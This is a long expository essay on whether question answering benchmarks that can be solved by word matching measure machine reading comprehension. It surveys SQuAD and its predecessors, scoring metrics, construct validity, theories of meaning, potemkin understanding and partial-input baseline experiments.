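# Do question answering benchmarks that can be solved from the text alone measure understanding?

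## Reading tests for machines and the objection to them

Question answering benchmarks are standard tests of how well a computer system handles language. In one long-established kind, researchers give the system a text, ask a question about it, and compare the system's answer with one that people have approved. The idea comes from schools, where teachers check whether children have understood a story by asking them about it. Researchers began giving children's tests to software in the late 1990s. Since 2015 they have built far larger tests, some with hundreds of thousands of questions, to train systems and rank them. On several of the best-known tests, the top systems now score higher than people. People still argue about whether those systems understand what they read, because a system can find many of the answers by matching the words of the question to the words of the text.

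### The parts of a test

Each item has a passage, a question and an answer. In an example from *SQuAD*, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a passage from a Wikipedia article on weather mentions that precipitation "falls under gravity", the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer is "gravity". *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2020) writes the task as a function, a = f(p, q). The system takes a passage p and a question q and returns an answer a, which most native speakers would have to accept as correct. The objection to these tests arises because the formula does not restrict how f gets from the input to the output.

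Researchers usually sort the tests into four formats. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2022) illustrates the differences with the passage "Einstein was born in 1879."

| Format | What the system gets besides the passage | What it has to return |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank (cloze) | Einstein was born in ___ | The missing word, 1879 |
| Select a span | When was Einstein born? | The place in the passage where "1879" stands |
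| Multiple choice | When was Einstein born? (a) 1879 (b) 1880 | Option (a) |
| Free answer | When was Einstein born? | "1879", in the system's own words |

A span is a run of consecutive words in the passage. Free answers matter most when the passage doesn't contain the answer. Zeng and colleagues take an example from DROP, a 2019 test that involves arithmetic. A painting with a high estimate of $12 million sold for $16.3 million, and the question is how many dollars above the estimate that was. The answer, 4300000, appears nowhere in the text. Of the 57 tests in that survey, 29 fit more than one of the four formats.

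The format of a test limits what its writer can ask. Rogers and colleagues point out that span questions work only where the text contains the answer, so they are hard to use for asking about an author's intentions or anything else the text implies but does not state. A test-writer who uses blanks has little control over what a reader needs to know to fill them. The missing word may complete a stock phrase or a well-known fact, or it may depend on something reported only in that passage.

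Scoring is simple for multiple choice: count the correct picks. For spans and short free answers researchers mostly use two measures. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to an approved answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit. It treats both answers as unordered collections of words and combines precision P (the share of the system's words that are in the approved answer) with recall R (the share of the approved answer's words that the system produced):

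F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a case where one person marked "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". If the short version is the approved answer, the long version scores zero on exact match. Its precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/2, so its F1 is 0.67. When a question has several approved answers, the scorer takes the highest F1, then averages over all questions.

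Differences of this sort, more than real disagreement, explain why people score only 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the SQuAD test set. Rajpurkar and colleagues got those figures by treating one crowd worker's answer as the prediction and the other workers' answers as the key. "Human performance" here therefore measures how often hurried, paid crowd workers highlight the same words, which is a much lower standard than the best a careful reader could do.

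Both measures also underrate modern language models, which write sentences where older systems selected spans of text. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, marked 1,288 answers from eight language models by hand and compared those marks with the automatic scores. The average correlation was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1. It rose to as much as 0.85 when another language model judged the answers. In a typical case, a model lost credit for answering "93.5%" where the key had "93.5". A recent model can therefore get a low exact-match score just because its answers contain a few extra characters.

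### Three kinds of knowledge

Critics of these tests usually have in mind something a reader brings to a text that the text leaves out. Storks, Gao and Chai (2019), in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, introduce it with a two-sentence story by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Jack needs money, so he shakes his piggy bank and is disappointed when it makes no sound.

Readers infer that the bank was empty, though this isn't in the story. The full reasoning is surprisingly long. A piggy bank is a container for coins. Coins are money, and they are metal. Metal is hard, so coins rattle when someone shakes the container. There was no rattle, so there were no coins, and Jack still has no money. A reader may also guess that Jack is a child, since piggy banks mostly belong to children.

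Storks and colleagues distinguish three kinds of knowledge that go into this sort of reading:

- *Linguistic knowledge* is knowledge of the language itself: word meanings, grammar, how sentences hang together. It is what connects "it" in the second sentence to the piggy bank in the first.
- *Common knowledge* consists of well-known facts that people do state when they need to, such as that canine distemper is a disease of domestic animals. That coins are metal would seem to belong here.
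- *Commonsense knowledge* is what nearly everyone takes for granted and so hardly anyone bothers to say. Someone who sees a six-foot person carrying a two-foot person, and hears that they are father and son, doesn't ask which is which. That hard things rattle in a hollow container is knowledge of this kind.

Common and commonsense knowledge make up *outside knowledge*, which is whatever a reader needs to know that the passage does not state. The *linguistic context* is the wording of the passage and the question.

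How much a test demands depends heavily on what the test-writer asks. "What did Jack shake?" can be answered from the wording alone, while "Was there any money in the piggy bank?" requires the whole chain of inference about coins and rattling. In a span test, a system can get full marks on "Why was Jack disappointed?" by copying out "it made no sound", without understanding what the silence meant, even though this question seems the deepest of the three because it asks for a reason.

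### The objection

Storks and colleagues raise the objection in their survey, writing that not all question answering benchmarks require outside knowledge and reasoning, so "many can be solved only based on linguistic context without a deep understanding". They support the premise by citing a 2018 paper by Ostermann and colleagues, who made MCScript, a test that deliberately includes questions about everyday knowledge. Storks and colleagues don't specify in that sentence how many benchmarks they mean.

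One of their cases is SQuAD. They write that its original form "did not require any external knowledge or reasoning to solve", because the answers were spans that a system could find from the linguistic context. This is slightly overstated. Rajpurkar and colleagues had labelled 192 SQuAD questions by hand, allowing more than one label each, and judged that 9.1% took some world knowledge to connect the question with the right sentence. To answer "Which governing bodies have veto power?", for example, a reader has to know that the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union are governing bodies. Another 13.6% involved putting several sentences together. But the most common difficulties by far were differences in sentence structure (64.1%) and synonyms (33.3%), which both require linguistic knowledge. So the objection fits most of SQuAD, though not all of it.

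The objection contains two claims. The first is that a system can get the answers from the wording alone, which researchers can check by experiment. The second is that getting answers this way falls short of deep understanding, and whether that is true depends on what one takes understanding to be. The objection is aimed at the tests. If a test is easy, its scores are poor evidence either way, because a system that understood everything it read would pass too. Showing that a test is easy therefore does not show that the systems passing it understand nothing.

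A stronger complaint, often confused with this one, is that a system can answer some questions without reading the passage. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) describe this problem in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, where they turned news headlines into fill-in-the-blank questions such as "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X". A simple program that has learned which words tend to follow which in the *Daily Mail* will fill in "cancer" whatever the article contains.

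A question can be open to one of these complaints without the other. In the Jack story, a system that copies "it made no sound" needs the passage but uses it shallowly. In MCScript, as Storks and colleagues note, many of the questions rest purely on commonsense knowledge, so a system that has such knowledge can answer them without the passage. A test-writer who prevents shallow use of the passage by requiring more outside knowledge may therefore produce questions that can be answered without reading it. Some questions have both problems. A system can answer "What causes precipitation to fall?" by matching "precipitation" and "fall" against the passage, and anyone who remembers a little school physics can answer it without the passage.

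### From school worksheets to SQuAD

Programs that answered questions about stories go back at least to 1977, when Lehnert built QUALM. The modern line of tests starts in 1999 with *Deep Read*, for which Hirschman, Light and colleagues bought remedial reading worksheets for American schoolchildren in grades 3 to 6. The worksheets came with answer keys. They provided 60 short news-like stories for developing a system and 60 more for testing it, each with a who, what, when, where and why question.

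Hirschman and colleagues made their system crude on purpose. It treated the question and each sentence of the story as a bag of words, ignoring order and structure, and picked the sentence that shared the most words with the question. One question was "Who gave books to the new library?" The right sentence, about Thomas Jefferson giving thousands of books, shares only the word "books" with it. Reducing words to their stems adds a second match, between "gave" and "giving". A name-spotter that labels Jefferson as a person, and "who" as a request for one, adds a third. With such additions the system found the right sentence nearly 40% of the time, compared with 4 or 5% by chance. It did worst on "why" questions, at around 20%. Hirschman and colleagues concluded that answering the remaining 60% would clearly require better grammar, better semantics and knowledge of the world.

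A year later Riloff and Thelen, in *A Rule-based Question Answering System for Reading Comprehension Tests*, reached 40% on the same worksheets with hand-written scoring rules. Their program, Quarc, gave a sentence six points for each verb it shared with the question and three for each other shared word, with bonuses for clues such as a person's name when the question asked who. They wrote that such tests presumably require a reader to understand important aspects of the story, but also that Quarc did not use "deep language understanding". Together these remarks outline the later objection, but it had little force while word matching still got most questions wrong.

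In *MCTest* (2013), Richardson, Burges and Renshaw published 660 stories by crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online), with four multiple-choice questions per story. Richardson and colleagues kept the stories fictional so that the answer would typically be found only in the story itself, and simple enough for a young child so that a system would need less world knowledge. For researchers who wanted to train neural networks, the main drawback was that the dataset was too small.

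Hermann and colleagues solved that in 2015 by automatically generating about a million questions from newspaper articles. CNN and the *Daily Mail* put bullet-point summaries on their articles, and blanking out one name in a bullet point turns it into a question. An article about the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson yielded a sentence about "Producer X" declining to press charges, with "Oisin Tymon" as the answer. To deal with the "breast X" problem, they replaced every name with a code, so that Clarkson became "ent212", and reshuffled the codes each time an article came up, which made background facts about Clarkson useless. They wrote that performance on the resulting questions "truly measures reading comprehension capability".

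This fixes the problem it addresses, because a system now needs the article. But the system may not need to do much with it. By their own statistics, the answer to 30.5% of the CNN test's questions is the name that occurs most often in the article. In 2016 Chen, Bolton and Manning examined the test in detail in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*. According to Rajpurkar and colleagues' summary, they found that the test required less reasoning than people had thought and that scores were close to the highest anyone could get.

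SQuAD, from the same year, went back to questions written by people. Crowd workers wrote 107,785 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The instructions urged them to use their own words, and the web page disabled copying and pasting. Word overlap alone gave an F1 of about 20%. A statistical model built on word matches and sentence structure reached 51.0%, compared with 86.8% for humans. But the model picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time, and most of its errors were in where the answer span started and ended.

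### Where the scores stand

The gap closed fast. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test, listed 77.8% as the best published F1 on SQuAD by November 2016, a few months after SQuAD came out. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, SQuAD was already saturated by the time of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and newer models then quickly saturated two successors, SQuAD 2.0 and the conversational test CoQA.

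SQuAD 2.0 added about 50,000 questions that the passage does not answer, and a system has to recognise them and abstain. In a 2019 survey, Storks and colleagues wrote that this "takes a deep understanding". On the official SQuAD leaderboard, people score 86.8% exact match and 89.5% F1, while the leading system of June 2021 scored 90.9% and 93.2%. These scores don't show whether systems had gained deep understanding within two years of the survey or the test had never required it.

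Saturating a test is different from passing the human score on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of the difference to get R, then compute an index, exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and about 0.02 when the gap is two standard errors. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often. Keeping the test questions private made little difference.

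In 2025, Ho and colleagues chose four reading tests that they considered not yet fully solved, including DROP and Quoref, which tests whether a system can keep track of who or what a phrase refers to. A good part of the remaining gap to a perfect score came from the scoring method. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, scored 34.2% on DROP by exact match and 83.3% when graded by the most reliable of their judge models. On Quoref, its score rose from 61.0% to 89.7% with the same change in scoring.

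The argument continued after scores reached the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues note in a footnote that saturation means a task is "solved" only if the benchmark was valid, that is, if it measured what its makers said it measured. The objection is that these benchmarks were not valid. If word matching is enough to pass, a skilled word-matcher and a system that understood the passage would both get a perfect score, so a rise from 93% to 99% does not help tell them apart. Keller and Eisenmann, writing in July 2026 with all these results available, still describe what benchmark performance reveals about the models' underlying cognition as "highly disputed".

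## Deciding what the score is meant to show

A system that gets 93% on SQuAD has shown that it can answer SQuAD questions. Concluding that it understands what it reads takes further assumptions. Psychologists have studied such assumptions since the 1950s, because they try to measure qualities such as intelligence and personality that nobody can observe directly. They call the subject *construct validity*. A test has high construct validity if it measures the quality its makers say it measures.

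Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the step from score to conclusion as a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw. A modest inference is that a system that scores 93% on this test would score about 93% on new questions from the same source. This assumes that the system did not train on the test questions, that the questions are independent random draws from one source, and that there are enough of them. Inferring that the system understands what it reads requires much more, including the assumption that a system can't reach 93% by matching words. Critics of SQuAD reject that assumption, though they accept the score.

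On this approach, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, so a test such as SQuAD can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a four-step procedure from educational testing: state the inference precisely, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. With reading tests, the last step will often mean replacing the claim that a model "understands the passage" with something like "finds the sentence that answers the question".

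### How often benchmark makers define their target

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. In 78.2% of cases, the benchmark's makers had defined what they were trying to measure. But the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the benchmarks had an uncontested definition. Just over half of all the benchmarks (53.4%) came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

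These percentages are rough. One main reviewer coded each article, and where two people coded the same one, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review also barely covers the SQuAD generation of tests, because its search required the words "language model" or "LLM" and found only 14 candidates from 2018 and 2019.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

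1. Define the phenomenon, and measure its components separately if it has any.
2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task, not just the ones that are easy to get hold of.
4. When reusing older data, state its weaknesses and compare results with the original.
5. Prepare for contamination (test questions turning up in a model's training data), for instance by keeping some questions back.
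6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the target.
8. Explain why the task and the scoring fit the definition.

The second is the hardest to follow in a reading test, because reading draws on so much else. When a benchmark needs world knowledge that it isn't meant to measure, Bean and colleagues suggest testing models on that knowledge directly and adjusting the scores. For the story of Jack's silent piggy bank, this would mean asking separately whether coins rattle in a shaken container. A system that doesn't know that they do will get the piggy bank question wrong however carefully it reads.

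### Accounts of what a reader has to grasp

To decide what a reading test should measure, we need an account of reading comprehension. The psychologist Walter Kintsch published one, the construction–integration model, in 1988. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020) apply it to tests for machines in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*.

In Kintsch's model, a reader builds three representations of a text. The *surface structure* holds the words and grammar. The *textbase* is a set of propositions, roughly the individual statements in the text, with links between neighbouring ones. The *situation model* represents the events as a whole, including where and when they happen, what causes what, and what the people involved are trying to do. In the "construction" stage, the reader forms the propositions and links them locally, sometimes using background knowledge. In the "integration" stage,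 the reader fits them into a coherent whole. The stages overlap, and the reader keeps revising.

Sugawara and colleagues illustrate the levels with a story in which a princess climbs out of a tower window while her mother is asleep, wanders a long way and then goes into a forest. "Who climbed out of the castle?" is a surface question, since a reader needs only the subject of the first sentence. "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" is meant to test the textbase, since the reader has to connect "she" with the princess and see that climbing out of the window was an escape. "What would happen if her mother was not sleeping?" requires a situation model, because the answer (the princess would soon be caught) describes something that never happens in the story.

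They concede that the question about wandering may not work as planned. "Where" asks for a place, and a system might succeed just by looking for one. So a system may answer a question at a different level from the one its writer intended. They therefore want tests to provide evidence of how a system reaches its answer, as well as the answer itself, through questions that block shortcuts and tasks that require an explanation. They do not insist that machines read the way people do.

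In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue that test-makers choose questions for being difficult and give too little thought to what the questions are about. They compare this to training as a sprinter by doing whichever gym exercises look hard. They propose starting with a list of what a reader should know after reading a given kind of text. For a short story, they list where everything is, what happens in what order, what causes each event, and why the characters act as they do.

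Their example is a few lines about a dog called Rover, who runs out of the door, barks when he feels the rain and runs straight back in. A full answer to "Why did Rover run inside?" has to explain why he did that instead of staying put. He was outside, things outside in the rain get wet, running inside would put him inside, and he would rather be dry, as most dogs would. Hardly any question-writer would think to ask about most of these steps, because they are obvious to human readers. Tests written by people therefore have a large gap, because people ask about what interests them.

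In a pilot experiment, Dunietz and colleagues took two stories from RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese school students, and wrote 201 multiple-choice questions that covered their list. XLNet, a language model from 2019, had scored about 82% on RACE. It scored 37% on the new questions, compared with 15% for guessing and an average of 96% for two human readers. The questions came in groups that asked for the same information in different words. When credit required getting every question in a group right, XLNet's score fell to 20% and the human readers' average fell only to 93%.

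These results come from two stories, two human readers and one old model, so they don't show how today's systems would perform. The writers also built the wrong options from words in the passage and small changes to the right answer, so XLNet's errors may be due to the tempting options as much as to the content. Still, asking for the same fact twice is a simple precaution that most tests lack.

In *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) defend question answering as the way to test reading. They postulate that a person or machine understands a passage "if it can correctly answer arbitrary questions about that text". They call this sufficient for understanding but not necessary, since a reader can show understanding in other ways. They use questions because linguists have no formal notation that captures the full meaning of a paragraph, so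 a tester has to use ordinary language.

The word "arbitrary" matters most here, because a real test contains a limited set of questions of the kinds its writers thought of. Gardner and colleagues say that most existing tests hardly go beyond who did what to whom in a single sentence. They would like questions about negation, keeping track of people through a paragraph, the author's purpose and implications. For example, someone who reads that Bill loves Mary and that Mary has just learned she has cancer should also know that Bill will be sad.

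Gardner's group and Dunietz's group both judge understanding by a system's answers, and differ mainly over how to choose the questions. Sugawara's group also considers how the system reached its answers. If only the answers matter, a shortcut is bad because a system that relies on it will fail other questions about the same passage. If the process matters too, the shortcut is a defect even in a system that never fails. The answers-only standard is easier to use when evaluating a test, because evaluators can check whether a system meets it by asking more questions.

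### Whether text alone can give a system meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that one class of systems cannot learn meaning at all, whatever its scores. The class is language models in a strict sense: systems trained only to predict strings of text. By *form* they mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. *Meaning* is a relation between form and something outside language:

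M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents (what speakers are trying to get across) that people can use them to convey. On their account, to understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. A language model's training data contains only expressions, so they conclude that the model has too little information to learn the relation.

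They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which it has seen in similar exchanges. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never connected the words "stick" or "bear" with real things, so it has no useful reply.

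Bender and Koller's argument exempts systems trained on reading tests. They say that such data goes beyond form because it specifies how pieces of text relate in meaning, and that a sufficiently sophisticated system might learn some aspects of meaning from it. Their argument therefore doesn't decide whether a system trained on SQuAD understands anything. As stated, it also doesn't cover most current chatbots, because developers train them on images and on people's ratings of their answers as well as on text.

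Bender and Koller distrust SQuAD for other reasons. Crowd workers wrote questions that nobody really wanted to ask, and if a system scores higher than the annotators' agreement with one another, Bender and Koller think the test probably contains statistical artifacts. This is plausible for SQuAD, where people disagree largely about which words to highlight, and a system that has learned the most common habit will beat any individual worker. But that artifact accounts for only the last few points of the system's score and doesn't discredit the rest.

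One reply to the octopus thought experiment rejects Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) treats "grounded meaning" as a requirement of certain linguistic theories, and holds that language is the totality of texts. Bender and Koller had anticipated this kind of reply, and answered that it leaves out a core function of language, conveying what someone intends.

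Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reply with evidence from inside the models. They argue that we can learn little about how a model performs its training task from the task itself. They distinguish three levels of understanding: having concepts, keeping track of facts about the world, and grasping principles that unify many facts. As evidence of the first, they cite a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in pictures. When researchers raised this pattern's activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to generate claims that it was the bridge, which shows that the pattern helps produce the model's answers.

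Claude 3 Sonnet also processes images, so it is not a clean counterexample to a claim about text-only training. A different point from Beckmann and Queloz is more useful for reading tests. They find that the same model contains both sophisticated and crude mechanisms. A model might use something like a concept to answer one question and a memorised phrase to answer the next, and the score would not distinguish between the two right answers.

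Some sceptics go further than Bender and Koller. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that all the meaning in a conversation with a model is on the human side, however the technology develops, because of what it takes to participate in language. If that is right, no test result could ever be evidence that a model understands, so the view can't help anyone choose between a good reading test and a bad one.

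### Four kinds of question

Individual questions are easier to judge than whole theories of meaning. A useful way to judge a question is to ask whether answering it requires the passage and whether it requires outside knowledge. The story of Jack and his piggy bank can supply example questions for all four combinations.

| Needs the passage? | Needs outside knowledge? | Example | What a right answer shows |
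|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | What did Jack shake? | The system found the relevant words, possibly by matching |
| Yes | Yes | Was there any money in the piggy bank? | The system combined the story with facts about coins and noise, or guessed |
| No | Yes | What do people keep in piggy banks? | The system knows about piggy banks |
| No | No | What colour was Jack's pink piggy bank? | The system can read the question |

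Writers produce real questions like the pink piggy bank example by accident, when the wording of the question or the answer options gives away the answer.

Whether a question needs the passage also depends on who is answering. A child who has never heard of gravity needs the weather article to answer "What causes precipitation to fall?", but a modern language model can answer from prior knowledge acquired in training. As models learn more, they need the passage for fewer of the questions in the same benchmark.

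The objection that many benchmarks "can be solved only based on linguistic context" is about questions like "What did Jack shake?" It treats the absence of outside knowledge as a weakness, but there is a good case that it isn't one. Gardner and colleagues conclude that a reading test should not require outside facts that have nothing to do with the passage. Their example is "What is the population of the country Trump visited?", asked about an article that names the country but not its population. A reader could understand the article perfectly and still get this wrong. A question that needs only the text at least avoids this problem, because a wrong answer can't be due to missing facts about the world.

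Such questions can also be hard. Suppose a lease says that the tenant pays for repairs unless the landlord caused the damage or it was there before the lease began. Does the tenant pay for a window that the landlord broke? The answer follows from the wording and requires no special knowledge of leases or windows. Yet a system that matches words will find "tenant", "pays" and "repairs" close together and may well answer yes. Dunietz and colleagues even say that what matters is which facts an application needs from a text, and that "whether each proposition takes zero inference steps or seven is immaterial".

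In Kintsch's model, readers use background knowledge to build the situation model. Without it, they couldn't infer from Jack's disappointment that his piggy bank was empty. A test that requires no outside knowledge therefore can't support the claim that a system understands stories as people do. It can support the narrower claim that the system works out what a text states and what follows from the wording, provided that word matching wouldn't produce the same answers. Questions like the one about the lease meet that condition much more easily than most SQuAD questions. A text-only question is a poor test of reading when a shortcut can answer it, and questions that need outside knowledge can have shortcuts too.

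### When a test made for people is given to a model

Teachers have used questions like "What did Jack shake?" for generations, and a child who answers correctly has almost always understood the sentence. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a correct answer from a model may not show the same understanding.

Take the concept of a haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to the concept, such as possible definitions and possible haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct one. People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, an examiner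 can look for a small set of questions S, called a *keystone*, such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who gets the keystone right must therefore have the whole concept right, so a short exam can stand in for an endless one. But this guarantee covers only interpretations in F_h. Let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models can have. Mancoridis and colleagues show that the exam is valid for models if F_l = F_h, though it would be enough for F_l to lie inside F_h. A model that misunderstands the concept in a way no human would can still get the keystone right. They call this *potemkin understanding*.

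To look for it, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they did, the average "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them.

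The first of those figures, 0.55, is twice the models' actual error rate. Random guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the rate to make 1.0 correspond to guessing. The models got about 27% of the classifications wrong. The other two figures are ordinary error rates, and 40% is high for a model that has just given the right definition.

In another experiment, the models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged their own work. The average inconsistency was 0.22, again on a scale where 1 is random. Individual models ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, to 0.64 for GPT-4o. So at least some failures come from models contradicting themselves rather than from a stable but mistaken idea of the concept.

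The study's main weakness is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to a comparison group of people, although their argument depends on what people who can define a concept are able to do with it. Instead, they offer examples of mistakes that they think no one with the concept would make. Some are convincing, but it would not be strange for a student to recite the definition of the sunk cost fallacy and then fail to spot it in a Reddit post. If people do this often, a definition is not a keystone, and the models' failures are less alien than the name suggests. The researchers did try stricter keystones that required correct classifications as well as the definition, but these improved the models' later performance only modestly.

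All the models in the study are now well out of date, so the rates should not be applied to current ones, but the logical point doesn't depend on the rates. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) separately supports the premise that models err differently from people. It reports that language models do not react as humans do to small changes of wording that alter the meaning. Decades of successful use in schools are therefore not evidence that a reading test works on machines. Someone has to check separately which wrong methods a machine could use to pass.

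### Working backwards from the results

So far the makers of a test have had to say what it measures. One can also try to find out from the results. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the research institute released in September 2026, does this by looking at which models get which questions right. It builds on item response theory, a method from the psychology of testing. In its usual form with two abilities, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

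P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)))

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's levels of the two abilities, a₁ and a₂ are how strongly the question depends on each, and b reflects how difficult it is. The statistician supplies only the right and wrong answers, and the procedure estimates everything else.

Ai2 ran its version on the results of 100 language models on 16 benchmarks, with more than 34,000 questions. The procedure used no information about what each benchmark was for. It found two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning. Most benchmarks lined up with their stated purpose, but BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers usually count as a safety benchmark, lined up much more with reasoning. One BBQ question involves a grandfather and a grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who is who before any bias can show. A low BBQ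 score may therefore partly reflect poor reasoning.

None of the benchmarks that Ai2 names is a passage-and-question reading test, but the method would suit one. If scores on a supposed reading test varied with models' general knowledge and hardly at all with their scores on other reading tests, that would strongly suggest that the passages had little effect on the results. However, the method can separate two abilities only if some models have more of one and less of the other. If every model that reads well is also good at word matching, the two abilities will show up as one dimension, and the researchers will have to decide what to call it.

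The computer scientist Moritz Hardt's work suggests a more modest use for a score, which is to rank systems. Hardt has called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports his view that they are fundamentally broken but fixable. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he accepts most of the standard criticisms and asks why benchmarks nevertheless drove so much progress. His answer is that rankings carry over from one test to another, while absolute scores do not. Models that did better on ImageNet, the main image recognition benchmark of the 2010s, generally did better on other image tests too, even on a dataset that researchers had made as unlike ImageNet as they could. On this view, a SQuAD score of 93% can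 be evidence that a system is better than one with 80%, but it doesn't measure how much the system understands.

Hardt thinks that even this has become less reliable with language models. They train on huge amounts of web text, so one model may beat another because it has seen more material resembling the test. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same task data before testing. That would make the comparison fairer, but it wouldn't show what the better models are better at. If two systems both work by matching words, the more skilful one will score higher on every test that rewards word matching. A stable ranking is therefore evidence about reading only if some of the tests can't be solved by matching words.

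## Withholding the passage or the question

If a question tests reading, a system should need both the question and the passage to answer it. Researchers can check this by withholding one of the two and counting how many answers are still right. They call the result a *partial-input baseline*. It is a sensible first check on a benchmark because it requires no new questions and no agreed definition of understanding.

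### The procedure

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe four steps:

1. Decide which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every item in the training set and the test set down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

The third step matters because a model trained on complete items may do badly without a passage only because its training included no such items. Training on the questions alone gives a model the chance to learn any clues to the answers that they contain.

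A program that answers by selecting a span of text needs some text to select from, so a researcher can't just delete the passage. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) replaced the withheld part with random material. To withhold the question, they gave each passage a question from somewhere else and kept the original answer. To withhold the passage, they scattered the possible answers among random words. They kept the model's design the same throughout, so they could compare its score on each partial input with its score on the full input.

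The other comparison is with chance. A score of 50% without the passage is alarming if each question has ten options, but unremarkable if there are two, since guessing would average 50%.

### Five benchmarks of the 2010s

Kaushik and Lipton tried this on five benchmarks. Two of them were SQuAD and the CNN test, with its coded names. The others were:

- *The Children's Book Test (CBT).* The system reads 20 sentences from a children's book and fills in a missing word in the 21st, choosing from ten candidates. There are separate sets for names, common nouns, verbs and prepositions.
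- *Who-did-What.* The test-makers took pairs of news articles about the same event and removed a person's name from the first sentence of one. The system reads the other article and picks the name from 3.5 candidates on average. The makers had already thrown out some questions that simple tricks would solve, such as choosing the most frequent name.
- *bAbI.* A program generates 20 kinds of simple puzzle from templates, with a vocabulary of about 150 words.

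They used three neural networks, all strong designs at the time. A key-value memory network, which they ran on bAbI and CBT, stores pieces of the passage and looks up those that fit the question. A gated attention reader, which they ran on CNN, Who-did-What and two of the CBT sets, goes over the passage several times, refining its representation of each word, and then assigns a probability to each candidate answer. QANet, which they ran on SQuAD, encodes the passage and the question separately, links the two, and predicts where the answer is in the passage.

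| Benchmark | Network | Full input (%) | Question only (%) | Passage only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT, names | Memory network | 35.0 | 29.1 | 24.1 |
| CBT, common nouns | Memory network | 37.6 | 32.4 | 24.4 |
| CBT, verbs | Memory network | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| CBT, prepositions | Memory network | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| CBT, names | Gated attention | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| CBT, common nouns | Gated attention | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
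| CNN | Gated attention | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | Gated attention | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| SQuAD, exact match | QANet | 70.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| SQuAD, F1 | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

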